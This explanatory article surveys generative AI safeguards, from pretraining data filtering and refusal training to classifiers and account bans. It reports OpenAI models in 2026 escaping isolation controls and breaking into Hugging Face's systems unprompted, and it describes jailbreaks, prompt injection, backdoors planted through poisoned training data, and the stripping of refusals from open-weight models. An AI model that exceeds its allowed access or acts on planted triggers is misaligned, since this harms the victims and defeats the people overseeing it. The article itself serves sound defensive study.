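# Generative AI safety in practice: training data, prompt and output filters, testing, and blocking users

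## What generative AI safety work covers

Generative AI safety, as companies practise it, means keeping a generative model from producing harmful material and keeping people from using it to do harm. A generative model is a program that produces text, images, audio, video or computer code in response to a request, or prompt. The harms range from insults and bad medical advice to fraud, malicious software, child sexual abuse material and help with building weapons. Measures against these harms are called safeguards. A developer may leave dangerous documents out of the training data or train the model to refuse certain requests. Companies also filter prompts and outputs, and close the accounts of people who abuse the model. They test these safeguards before and after release, which is important because none of the available methods is wholly reliable, according to Clifford's overview for policymakers,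 *Preventing AI Misuse*.

### From training data to user

A generative model is a neural network, in effect a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Its behaviour comes from training, which changes the weights whenever the model makes a mistake on an example, rather than from rules that programmers write line by line. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, estimates that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. In pretraining, the first stage and often the one that takes the most data and computing power, the model learns to predict text by training on a very large collection, much of it from the web. The pretrained model can continue a text, but it does not reliably answer questions or decline to. Developers therefore fine-tune it on a much smaller set of examples and graded answers.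 Safety fine-tuning is the part of this later training that teaches a model which requests to refuse and how to answer sensitive ones.

A finished model is a file of weights that does nothing until someone runs it. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, a set of policy proposals on cybersecurity, distinguishes between developers, inference providers (which host and run models), and deployers (which serve models or applications to end users). One company can hold all three roles, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. A bank with a support chatbot on its website is usually only a deployer. Its software sends each customer's question to an inference provider and displays the reply.

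A company's options for reducing harm depend on whether it develops, hosts or deploys the model. Only the developer chooses the pretraining data. The host handles traffic from many customers and can filter it or cut a customer off. The deployer sees less traffic but knows what the product is for, so a bank, for example, can confine its chatbot to banking. *Position* (2026), a paper on how alignment methods could serve censors, compares methods of control by what they require. Filtering pretraining data requires access to the whole training pipeline, very high computing resources and high expertise. Fine-tuning requires access to the weights and moderate to high computing resources and expertise. Controls at run time need little computing power and are easy to change.

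Filters are easier to add than changes to pretraining data, but they are also easier to remove, since anyone who runs the system can switch them off. If information is left out of the pretraining data, the model cannot produce it unless later training or the prompt supplies it. However, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that experiments on pretraining data are expensive, error-prone and slow to produce results.

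All this assumes that a company keeps the model's weights to itself. Some developers publish them, and anyone can then download the model, run it and alter it. Users can run an open-weight model without a hosting service, so nobody has to pass an account check or send prompts through a filter, and the developer has no logs to review. The downloaded model keeps the refusals it learned in fine-tuning, but users can remove them with further training. Anderljung and Hazell add in *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse* that users can restore abilities that the developer removed, and that no one can undo the release if severe harm follows. The International AI Safety Report weighs these risks against the benefits for research and commerce, particularly for people with few resources.

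### One request, step by step

Suppose someone asks a coding assistant for a program that secretly records what another person types. A software firm deploys the assistant, and a large developer trained the model and hosts it.

The first check is on the user, before any prompt is sent. OpenAI's guide for deployers, *Safety best practices*, recommends having users register and log in, and notes that asking for a credit card or identity card reduces risk further. Developers may also reserve their most sensitive capabilities for people they have vetted. OpenAI does this with its Daybreak programme for cyber defenders and its Rosalind model for the life sciences, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

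The user in the example has an ordinary account, so the message goes through. The deployer's software then combines it with a system prompt, standing instructions that might limit the model to programming questions. Deployers can also cap message length, or replace the free text box with a menu, which leaves much less room for abuse.

The prompt filter comes next. It uses a classifier, a model that scores text or images for harm, and blocks anything that scores above a threshold the company chooses. The filter can flag harmless content (a false positive) or let harmful content through (a miss). Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false positives, and raising it does the reverse, so reducing both requires a better classifier.

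Because harmful requests are rare, even a small error rate produces many false positives. In an invented example, a filter checks a million prompts, of which 100 are harmful. It catches 95 of the harmful prompts and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, which is 9,999 harmless prompts. About 99 in every 100 flags are therefore mistakes.

Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes classifiers that are themselves versions of Claude. Several can run at once during a conversation. If one detects a likely attempt to create malware, the system can let the conversation continue but add instructions to the system prompt to steer the answer. In a narrow set of cases, it stops the model from answering. Anthropic also compares hashes (short digital fingerprints) of uploaded images with databases of known child sexual abuse material. This method finds only copies of images already on file.

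If the request for the recording program gets past the filter, the model itself may refuse it. The user may then try a jailbreak, a way of prompting that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. Rephrasing the request or breaking it into smaller steps sometimes works, although the International AI Safety Report found that such attacks had become harder.

In prompt injection, someone other than the user plants instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page or a file, so that the model follows them instead of the user's. A programmer who asks the assistant to summarise a file containing such instructions has done nothing wrong and may be the victim. OpenAI's guide for deployers also applies the term to users who type such instructions themselves. This blurs a useful distinction, because banning an account works against a dishonest user but not against instructions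 planted in a file.

After the model writes an answer, an output filter can score that too. It may catch a harmful answer to a prompt that looked innocent, including one produced by a successful jailbreak. Attackers can disguise a question in many ways but still need a usable answer, though some ask the model to disguise the answer too.

Some misuse is visible only across many interactions, such as thousands of near-identical political messages from a single account, which suggest an influence campaign. Anthropic therefore summarises individual interactions and analyses the summaries together to find patterns across an account. 日本時事新聞 reported that OpenAI uses both AI agents and human reviewers in its later investigations and can gather evidence across several accounts. The outcome may be a warning or, in severe cases, account closure.

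When a request comes through another firm's product, the host may not know who sent it. OpenAI asks deployers to attach a safety identifier to each request, a hashed username or email address that stays the same for each user. This lets OpenAI trace abuse to one user, with less risk of disrupting access for the firm's other users. If that user is banned, the account check at the start of the next request blocks them, though they may try to get around the ban by opening a new account.

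Not every product has all of these steps. Developers use several because each is imperfect and one can catch what another misses, an approach called defence in depth.

### Roots in content moderation

Social media platforms were already using many of these methods. Their Trust & Safety teams write rules for what users may post, run classifiers over the posts, send doubtful cases to human reviewers and suspend accounts. In May 2023 ActiveFence, a firm that sold such services and is now called Alice, proposed applying the same approach to generative AI. Alice's *Generative AI Safety by Design Framework* (2023) named four areas for action: training data, prompts, outputs and red teaming. In red teaming, people or programs that a company has hired or invited attack a system to find its weaknesses. For outputs, the framework recommended giving AI-generated content the same scrutiny as human content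 and using the strategies of Trust & Safety teams.

The comparison with social media moderation holds only in part. On a social network, other people see a post and some of them complain. A chatbot's answer usually has one reader, who asked for it, and a reader who wanted something harmful will not report it. Companies therefore have to rely more on automatic detection. They can also change the model that writes the answers, through its training data and safety fine-tuning, which a social network cannot do with the people who write its posts.

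ActiveFence's post is a short proposal from a vendor and offers no evidence that the four measures work. It is more useful as a record of the field in 2023, to compare with two later descriptions. Anthropic describes the work of its Safeguards team, which combines policy, enforcement, engineering and threat intelligence. *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, an August 2026 report from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, covers five practices at three levels. Pretraining data filtering and post-training techniques apply to the model, while monitoring and access control apply to deployment. Evaluation before release belongs to governance, because its results inform the decision to release and the design of the other safeguards.

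| Point of action | ActiveFence, 2023 | Anthropic, 2025 | GovAI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written rules | – | Usage policy, tested with outside experts | – |
| Pretraining data | Selection and protection of data | – | Data filtering |
| Later training | – | Work with fine-tuning teams | Post-training techniques |
| Use of the model | Prompt safeguards, output checks | Classifiers, steering, later investigation | Monitoring |
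| Accounts and access | – | Warnings, termination, blocks on fraudulent accounts | Access control |
| Testing | Red team | Safety, risk and bias evaluations | Evaluation before release |

The 2023 scheme covered content but not the people who use a model. This is odd for a scheme with origins in moderation, where suspending accounts is one of the oldest tools. Both later descriptions include suspending accounts. Some of the other gaps reflect differences in scope. GovAI looked only at extreme misuse by non-state actors, meaning cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Anthropic's team also deals with elections, mental health and political bias, where the company first has to decide what counts as harm.

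### Written rules

Before any training or filtering can begin, a developer has to decide what people may and may not use its models for, and it sets this out in a usage policy. Anthropic drafts its policy using a framework that considers physical, psychological, economic and societal harm, harm to individual autonomy, and the likelihood and scale of misuse. It then tests the policy with outside specialists in terrorism, radicalisation, child safety and mental health, who identify areas of concern. Anthropic examines how the model responds to difficult prompts in those areas.

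Before the 2024 US election, Anthropic worked with the Institute for Strategic Dialogue to find out when Claude might give outdated voting information. Anthropic then added a banner that pointed users to an authoritative source, without making Claude refuse questions. It also used advice from ThroughLine, a crisis support organisation, to shape how Claude responds to people who talk about self-harm, so that Claude does not simply refuse to engage.

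OpenAI's usage policies set expectations for people, and its Model Spec describes how the model should behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) distinguishes hard rules, which users and developers cannot override, from defaults, which apply until a user or developer asks for something else. The hard rules mostly prohibit behaviour that could contribute to catastrophic risks or direct physical harm, or that would break the law. Each instruction has an authority level, and when two conflict, the model should follow the one with the higher level. For example, a hard rule prohibits helping someone make a bomb. If a user asks for a mocking portrait of himself, only a default against abuse applies, so the model should generally play along.

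In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). It kept the same division of authority. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work subject to both. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new version close to the old in philosophy and practice. His main new complaint was that many of the added examples have obvious answers and so teach little about difficult cases.

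OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the Spec. In March it explained that training may lag behind changes to the Spec or teach something that contradicts it, and can never cover every situation. It also said that a model may give the right answers in training for unintended reasons and then fail in new situations.

Testers also need rules, preferably ones that do not belong to a single company. MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities that publishes benchmarks, wrote a list of hazards for its AILuminate safety test. The first full version, in December 2024, had twelve categories, including violent crime, child sexual exploitation, indiscriminate weapons, hate, privacy and self-harm. A common list lets testers compare models whose developers have different policies.

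Mowshowitz's complaint matters because everyone who applies the rules needs help with the difficult cases. Many of these cases are dual use, meaning useful for both harmless and harmful ends. The standard example is searching for software flaws, which defenders do to repair them and attackers do to exploit them. Suppose a policy forbids "assistance with hacking" without further detail. One person labelling training examples accepts an explanation of a known flaw, and another marks it as a violation. Fine-tuning on those labels teaches the model contradictory rules. A classifier trained on them gives such explanations middling scores, so small changes in wording can move a request above or below the threshold. Human reviewers applying the same policy ban some users and clear others for similar requests.

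Defence in depth does not help much here, because layers can compensate for each other's errors only when those errors differ. A test may also miss the problem if its answer key relies on the same vague rule. OpenAI says in its March explanation that the consequences of ambiguity grow as models become more capable and act more independently.

A precise policy can still block legitimate uses. Anderljung and Hazell give the example of a policy that bars a model from producing any text related to violence, which would stop it from analysing much of the world's fiction. They call this the misuse-use tradeoff and argue that it tends to get worse the closer a measure comes to the model's basic abilities. They advise using narrower measures where these suffice and accepting blunt ones where the possible harm is severe. Finer rules can also reduce the tradeoff, and Anthropic now sorts cybersecurity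 requests into four categories.

### Misuse and misbehaviour

A model can also do harm that nobody asked for. The International AI Safety Report separates malicious use from malfunctions, which include fabricated information, flawed code, and systems that escape human control. The October Model Spec makes a similar division. Mowshowitz lists its categories as harmful instructions from users or developers, manipulation by third parties, and failures that originate with the model. He would have split the last category, since a model that pursues the wrong goal differs from one that makes a mistake.

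In July 2026, during internal cybersecurity tests, OpenAI's models bypassed the controls meant to isolate them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI was running the models with reduced safeguards to measure their full abilities, and nobody had instructed them to attack Hugging Face. Banning users would not have helped, because no malicious user was involved.

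OpenAI's remedies were different. It now trains its most capable models without live internet access and can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). Some tools do protect against both misuse and misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, the November 2026 document behind that report, describes monitoring and blocking safeguards this way. But account checks and bans are meant to stop people with harmful aims, and companies design their filters largely with such people in mind, so most of the evidence about these safeguards concerns misuse.

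### Kinds of evidence

That evidence comes from training experiments, fixed tests and red-team trials. In a training experiment, researchers train models that differ only in their data or training method, so they can trace a difference in behaviour to its cause. These experiments are expensive, which often restricts them to models much smaller than commercial ones. Fixed tests cost less and give comparable results because everyone runs the same prompts, but real attackers are not limited to those prompts. In red-team trials, people do their best to break a system and adapt their attacks as they go. A successful attack proves that the system has a weakness, but if the attacks fail, the system may still have one that these attackers did not find in the time they had.

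Tests before release do not take place under ordinary conditions, and the International AI Safety Report warns of an "evaluation gap" because their results do not reliably predict what happens afterwards. Observing real traffic gives more direct evidence, but researchers can count only the misuse they detect. Company records of bans and reports also miss undetected misuse, and a rise in bans may mean more abuse or better detection. The company that publishes such figures is usually measuring its own product, and outsiders can seldom check them. A case report reconstructs one failure in detail, often including the decisions that led to it. It can reveal a weakness that existing tests were not designed to find, but it does not show how common that weakness is.

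## Experiments on filtering and corrupting pretraining data

A developer can try to keep a model from learning a dangerous subject by removing that subject from the pretraining data. The datasets contain hundreds of millions of documents, too many for people to read, so developers filter them with software. They start with the method that takes the least computation, which is to search each document for terms that seldom occur outside the subject. Most documents contain none. The rest can go to a classifier, because harmless documents may use the same terms as dangerous ones. A textbook chapter on vaccines, for example, shares much of its vocabulary with a paper on making a virus more infectious. The developer removes whatever the classifier scores above a threshold and usually adds other text so that the model still trains on the same amount. Some researchers instead replace only the relevant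 words with a blank marker and keep the rest of the document.

To test how a filter affects a model, researchers need to pretrain one model on filtered data and a matched one on unfiltered data, then ask both the same questions. Measuring the filter's accuracy is not enough, because the model might still learn the subject from the few documents the filter misses or infer it from harmless ones. Commercial models are unsuitable for this comparison because they also differ in size, data and later training.

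### Deep Ignorance

The most detailed public experiment comes from EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, and the UK AI Security Institute. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters (weights) on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). The first 500 billion tokens came from web pages. The last 50 billion, used in a stage called annealing, included more scientific papers and question-and-answer material.

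The team wanted to keep knowledge of biological threats out of the models. As a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, it used WMDP-Bio, a public test of dual-use biology, and 24,453 papers on the same topics. A language model extracted terms from part of this set, and 6,178 of them remained after a second check. The filter flagged any document that contained at least two of these terms. In tests it caught 98% of the relevant documents, but roughly half of the documents it flagged were harmless.

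The team's strong filter removed every document the list flagged, which was 8.42% of documents in the first stage and 9.36% in annealing. The weak filter did the same in the first stage, but in annealing a classifier reviewed the flagged documents and restored about half of them, so the filter removed only 4.96% of documents.

| Training data | Biothreat questions, multiple choice | Biothreat questions, answers scored singly | MMLU (general knowledge) | Average of four general tests |
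|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |

Random guessing scores 25% on either biothreat test. The second test measures the probability the model assigns to each answer separately, without showing it the four answers together, and the filtered models scored about the same as chance. Their higher multiple-choice scores may partly reflect skill at taking tests. On the original WMDP-Bio, always picking the longest answer scored 46%, and three other models all answered 405 of the questions correctly without being shown the question text. O'Brien and colleagues removed those 405, but subtler clues may remain in the rest.

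General ability changed only slightly, with both gains and losses. The weak filter did better than the strong one on one biothreat test and worse on the other, so a difference of a point or two between filters probably means little.

### Anthropic's experiment

Anthropic published a similar experiment in the same month, August 2025. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) set out to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They compared six ways of recognising it, using documents that Claude had written for the purpose. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given written instructions, did best, with an F1 score of 0.96 (F1 combines misses and false positives, and 1 is perfect). Sonnet was too expensive to run over the whole dataset, so they used a much smaller fine-tuned classifier that scored 0.94.

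When Chen and colleagues added Sonnet to review the documents a small classifier had flagged, the filter stopped working, and the model's score on harmful knowledge rose slightly. They suspect that real web documents differ too much from the synthetic ones in their test. Without matched training runs, they would have had good reason to choose this worse filter.

With the small classifier alone, accuracy on the harmful questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Anthropic calls this a 33% reduction because it counts only the margin above the 25% expected from guessing, and that margin fell from 8.7 percentage points to 5.8. At the chosen threshold, the team found no significant loss on any harmless test.

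This is weaker evidence than *Deep Ignorance*. The unfiltered model had little knowledge of the subject, so the filter had little to remove. Anthropic also measured its own models, gave their size only as "medium", and did not test whether retraining would restore the knowledge. Still, a different team using different data and a different filter got a result in the same direction.

### Finer filters in smaller models

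The follow-ups from 2026 use smaller models than the original test. They substitute medicine for the dangerous subject because models this small have too little knowledge of weapons for a test to detect its loss.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and compared removing whole documents with blanking out single tokens. Blanking out tokens worked better. The largest model trained this way predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. When whole documents were removed, the figure was about one thirtieth. Both kinds of model scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Token filtering also made the model slightly worse at biology, but did not measurably reduce its performance in other subjects.

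The effect grew with model size. That is the best reason so far to expect filtering to work in commercial models, although 1.8 billion parameters is far fewer than the largest of them have.

Rathi and Radford also tested the common worry that a model must know a subject to decline questions about it. After the same refusal training, the model trained with blanked tokens refused medical questions twice as often as the model trained on unfiltered data, and still answered ordinary requests. The model trained with whole documents removed refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

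### What a filter leaves in place

Models trained on filtered data can still use information supplied in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues generated 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. A filtered model that can search the web may therefore find information that was filtered out of its training data, though O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone with such a search tool could look it up without the model.

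Circuit breaking, a form of later training that scrambles the model's internal processing of harmful text, was a partial remedy. Models trained this way failed to answer harmful questions even when the prompt contained the answer, and combining circuit breaking with filtering worked better than either alone. No combination withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and put the relevant text in the prompt.

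Dual-use knowledge is also hard to remove cleanly. When Chen and colleagues set their filter to remove more, performance in chemistry and biology fell first. Better classifiers can reduce this misuse-use tradeoff but not eliminate it, because a vaccine researcher and an attacker need much of the same virology. O'Brien and colleagues took the line between dangerous and acceptable knowledge from an existing test rather than drawing their own.

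Filtering seems to work better for removing knowledge than for changing behaviour. Other researchers removed toxic text from pretraining data and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to jailbreak, even after safety fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise scientific knowledge comes from a small set of documents, whereas a model needs no special knowledge to be abusive or to go along with a harmful request. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly says that filtering appears to work better on broad domains of knowledge than on narrow behaviours.

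Filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training in *Deep Ignorance*. Changing the filter later is expensive, because a developer that wants to widen it, or to restore a subject it should have kept, has to pretrain again. A $476,000 computing contract covered the pretraining runs for *Deep Ignorance*, which produced models weaker than others of their size. Pretraining a leading system again would cost far more.

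Several large developers have said they filter pretraining data for harmful content. As of August 2025, none had given precise details about what they removed, how much they removed, or what effect this had, according to O'Brien and colleagues.

### Retraining an open-weight model

Filtering pretraining data is one safeguard among several for a model that stays on the developer's servers. Once the weights are public, users can avoid or remove most of the others, but every copy of the model lacks the filtered knowledge until someone adds it back. Developers of open biological models already rely on filtering. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that Evo 2's developers excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (the group that includes animals and plants), and that ESM3-open's developers excluded a large set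 of viral proteins.

The value of filtering depends partly on how hard it is to restore the missing knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning their models on the biothreat papers for up to 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens. The filtered models showed substantial resistance throughout, while defences added after pretraining failed more than ten times sooner. Circuit breaking, one of those defences, failed even after fine-tuning on harmless encyclopaedia articles, which did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge.

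In absolute terms, 300 million tokens is not much. The attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and running it for longer would have cost little more. O'Brien and colleagues think, but did not test, that the main obstacle would be getting good data, since building the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 and a truly dangerous collection would require rarer expertise.

Two later papers suggest that the resistance is less secure. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) found that a filtered model of about one billion parameters needed only about 100,000 tokens of medical text to catch up with its unfiltered counterpart. This result doesn't necessarily conflict with O'Brien and colleagues' figure of 300 million tokens, because the two studies used different tests. O'Brien and colleagues asked their model questions, while Glarou and Jaggi counted the tokens their model needed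 to predict medical articles as well as the unfiltered one did. A model can probably pick up the vocabulary and style of such articles quickly.

Glarou and Jaggi also slowed the recovery by adjusting the weights at regular intervals during pretraining to make the model worse at predicting a sample of the removed documents. Catching up then took about 2.1 million tokens, roughly 20 times as many as without these adjustments. At the smallest size they tried, it took only three times as many.

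The more serious challenge is to the *Deep Ignorance* models themselves. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) showed that the filtered model can learn the retraining material almost as fast as the unfiltered one after a change to its weights that takes little compute and leaves its answers the same. A similar change to the unfiltered model made it learn more slowly than the filtered one. Rosati and colleagues conclude that filtering may add little or no resistance of its own.

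Their test was short, with 293 updates and three runs per model. On questions held back from the retraining, the altered filtered model scored 54% and the unfiltered one 60%, with overlapping margins of error, so a small advantage may survive. Either way, the 300-million-token figure measures resistance to the attacks that O'Brien and colleagues tried and does not guarantee resistance to others. These results do not affect the finding that a filtered model has less knowledge of the filtered material at release.

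### Planted documents

Filtering is meant to remove documents that openly teach something dangerous, but an attacker can also publish documents designed to give the model a hidden behaviour, hoping that a developer will collect them from the web. This attack is called data poisoning. Its usual aim is to create a backdoor, which leaves the model behaving normally until a certain phrase, called the trigger, appears in its input.

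*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in language models of every size tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The team, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions, pretrained the larger models on proportionally more text and mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. A hundred were not enough. The largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so 250 documents made up just 0.00016% of its training data. Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of the training data, which for a large model would mean an enormous number of documents.

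The planted behaviour was to produce gibberish after the trigger. The team chose it because it can be measured directly after pretraining, without further training. Such gibberish is a nuisance, and perhaps a means of sabotage, but it does not help anyone build a weapon. The models had not been through safety fine-tuning, so the experiment could not show that 250 documents would undo it. Souly and colleagues say they did not assess whether such backdoors survive realistic safety training. In a related test, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean data slowly weakened the effect.

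In another experiment from the same paper, the team poisoned the fine-tuning data of finished models so that they refused harmful requests unless the trigger was present. Success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. To do this to a commercial model, however, an attacker would have to get poisoned examples into the developer's fine-tuning data, which is harder than posting pages on the web.

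A year later, in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) took up the open question of whether a backdoor survives later training. They poisoned only the pretraining data of models with up to 4 billion parameters, then trained the models on clean data, including safety examples, to act as agents that run commands on a user's computer. The backdoor survived, and with one kind of trigger the largest model issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts on 93% of the test prompts. With another kind, it did so on about 10%. On ordinary prompts it almost never issued the command, and its scores on standard tests looked normal.

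Those results come from poisoning 0.1% of the data, about 100 million tokens, which is more than 200 times what Souly and colleagues used. The attack still worked some of the time at 0.0005%, or about 500,000 tokens. But Hu and colleagues gave every model the same amount of text, so their experiment cannot separate the effect of the poisoned share from that of the absolute number of poisoned tokens. It does show that later training on clean data does not reliably remove the planted behaviour. That behaviour was again something other than answering forbidden questions, so it is still unknown how little poisoned web text could undo refusals.

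Later training on clean data can sometimes disable a backdoor. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), the researchers planted a backdoor during fine-tuning by poisoning 2% of the refusal examples, and it succeeded on more than 90% of prompts with the trigger. Later training on clean pairs of better and worse answers disabled it. The same kind of training made almost no difference in Hu and colleagues' agents. The results may differ because of the stage at which the attacker planted the behaviour, but the two experiments differ in too many other ways to tell.

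### Abuse images in training data

The first problem with image data is that some of it is illegal to possess. LAION-5B, a public dataset released in 2022, consisted of more than five billion links to images on the web, with captions. The developers of Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image generator, trained early versions on parts of it. In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported finding 3,226 entries that he suspected linked to child sexual abuse material, and outside checks confirmed about 1,000 of them. LAION, the German non-profit behind the dataset, withdrew it. In August 2024 it released a new version without 2,236 links that matched lists from child protection organisations. Neither step affected the copies that people had already downloaded or the models they had already trained.

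Removing child sexual abuse material before training is now the accepted standard, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists it among the widely recognised means of making models safer. Developers can compare images with hashes of known abuse material and use classifiers to look for images not yet on any list. The dual-use problem hardly arises, since no legitimate product needs these images. Even without them, though, a model can combine things it has learned separately, such as what children look like and what adult pornography looks like. In 2024, the child protection group Thorn and the non-profit All Tech Is Human therefore also advised developers to keep depictions of children apart from adult sexual content in their training data.

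## Experiments on training models to refuse

A model pretrained on filtered data can still learn enough chemistry, law or programming to help someone do harm. Developers therefore fine-tune the model on a safety dataset after pretraining to teach it to refuse harmful requests. Getting it to refuse the right requests is difficult. A model that has only learned to avoid certain words will refuse harmless questions that contain them and answer harmful ones that don't.

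### Building a safety dataset

A developer divides its usage policy into categories such as fraud, hate speech and private information, and writes a specification of acceptable answers for each. It then collects prompts for every category. Staff and contractors can write some, models can generate others, and a company with a popular chatbot can draw on real conversations. The dataset also needs harmless prompts that resemble the harmful ones, because otherwise the model could score perfectly in training by refusing everything on the subject.

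Each prompt comes with a target answer, a rule for grading the model's answer, or both. The rows below are invented examples about doctor's notes. They use the three kinds of response that Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues describe in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), a paper on the safety training of OpenAI's GPT-5.

| Prompt | Type | Target answer | Grading rule |
|---|---|---|---|
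| What does a doctor's note need to include for my employer to accept it? | Harmless | Lists the usual contents and suggests checking the employer's policy | Fails if it refuses or lectures |
| How do employers spot fake doctor's notes? | Dual use | Explains in general terms that employers may contact the clinic | Fails if it helps someone make a more convincing fake |
| I'm not ill, but write me a doctor's note so I can skip work. | Harmful | Declines and offers to draft a request for a day's leave | Fails if it produces a usable note |

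All three prompts mention doctor's notes, so the model cannot use those words to decide which to refuse.

People check part of this work, and other models check much of the rest. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 mentions workers on outside platforms who compare answers, evaluate safety and attack the models. OpenAI gives a judge model the specification for a category and discards target answers that the judge rates as unsafe. Such judges make mistakes. The one Yuan and colleagues used to sort prompts by intent leaned towards caution and marked some arguably dual-use prompts as malicious.

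### Training methods

The simplest way to use the dataset is imitation, also called supervised fine-tuning. The developer gives the model a prompt x and a target answer made up of tokens y1, y2, y3 and so on, then adjusts the weights to reduce

loss = −[log p(y1 | x) + log p(y2 | x, y1) + log p(y3 | x, y1, y2) + …]

Here p is the probability the model assigns to each token, given the prompt and the tokens before it. The loss falls as the model becomes more likely to write the target answer. Imitation teaches a style of answering well, but it trains the model only on good answers, so the model learns nothing directly about bad ones.

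Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a label for the better one. For the harmful prompt in the table, the better answer is the refusal. For the harmless one, it is the list. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the developer first uses the pairs to train a reward model, which gives every answer a score r. Its training reduces

loss = −log σ(r(better) − r(worse))

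where σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If the scores differ by 2, the reward model puts the chance that a person prefers the higher-scoring answer at about 88%. The developer then trains the language model to write answers y that raise

r(y) − β × log[p(y | x) / p₀(y | x)]

where p₀ is the model before this stage. The second term is a penalty for moving away from that model, and β sets its strength. Without the penalty, training can lead to strange text that happens to exploit errors in the reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does without a reward model. If L stands for the logarithm in the formula above, DPO reduces

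loss = −log σ(β × L(better) − β × L(worse))

which makes the better answer more likely relative to the worse one.

Collecting preferences from people is slow, and for harmful prompts it means paying them to read harmful text. Anthropic's Constitutional AI, introduced in 2022, used a model to judge harm, guided by a list of written principles. The model answered harmful prompts, criticised its answers against a principle and rewrote them, and Anthropic fine-tuned it on the rewritten versions. The fine-tuned model then wrote pairs of new answers, and a model chose the one in each pair that better fitted a principle. Anthropic used these choices as preference data for reinforcement learning. People still supplied the preferences about helpfulness. Anthropic continues to train Claude towards a written constitution.

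With imitation and preference training, the model has to infer the policy from examples. Deliberative alignment, which OpenAI used for its o1 and o3 models, teaches the model to reason about the text of the policy before it answers. Yuan and colleagues describe these steps:

1. The developer adds the relevant specification to a prompt, with an instruction to consult it.
2. A reasoning model writes out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, and then an answer.
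3. A judge model that also has the specification removes examples with unsafe answers.
4. The developer takes the specification out of the prompt and fine-tunes the model to reproduce the reasoning and the answer from the prompt alone.
5. Reinforcement learning then rewards the model for handling safety prompts correctly.

The fourth step uses the same loss as ordinary imitation, but the target now includes reasoning about the policy. The trained model can therefore apply rules that are no longer in its prompt.

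Reinforcement learning also needs a reward for answering harmless prompts. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) averages a score from a model that rates how helpful the answer is with one from GPT-5-mini, which checks whether the answer is a refusal. The paper also sets out a five-step scale of refusal severity, from a direct answer to a shutdown, in which the model refuses even safe related requests, scolds the user or ends the conversation.

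### Grading the answer instead of the request

Refusal training usually treats each prompt as either safe or unsafe. Yuan and colleagues at OpenAI give an example of how brittle this approach can be. They asked o3 for the electrical details of setting off fireworks from a distance. o3 answered in full when they worded the question as a technical problem, but refused in one line when they asked for the same information in slightly more suspicious terms.

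Their alternative, safe completion, grades the answer. It follows the steps of deliberative alignment, but the target answers come in the three kinds shown in the table on doctor's notes, and the reward in reinforcement learning is

reward = h × s

The safety score s is 1 for an answer that complies with the policy, 0 for a severe or definite violation, and in between for a borderline case. The helpfulness score h also runs from 0 to 1. An answer can score well by doing what the user asked or by giving clear reasons and useful alternatives. Suppose a full answer to a dangerous request has h = 1 and s = 0, so its reward is 0. A bare refusal with h = 0.1 and s = 1 earns 0.1, and a general explanation without usable detail might earn 0.6, so training would favour the explanation.

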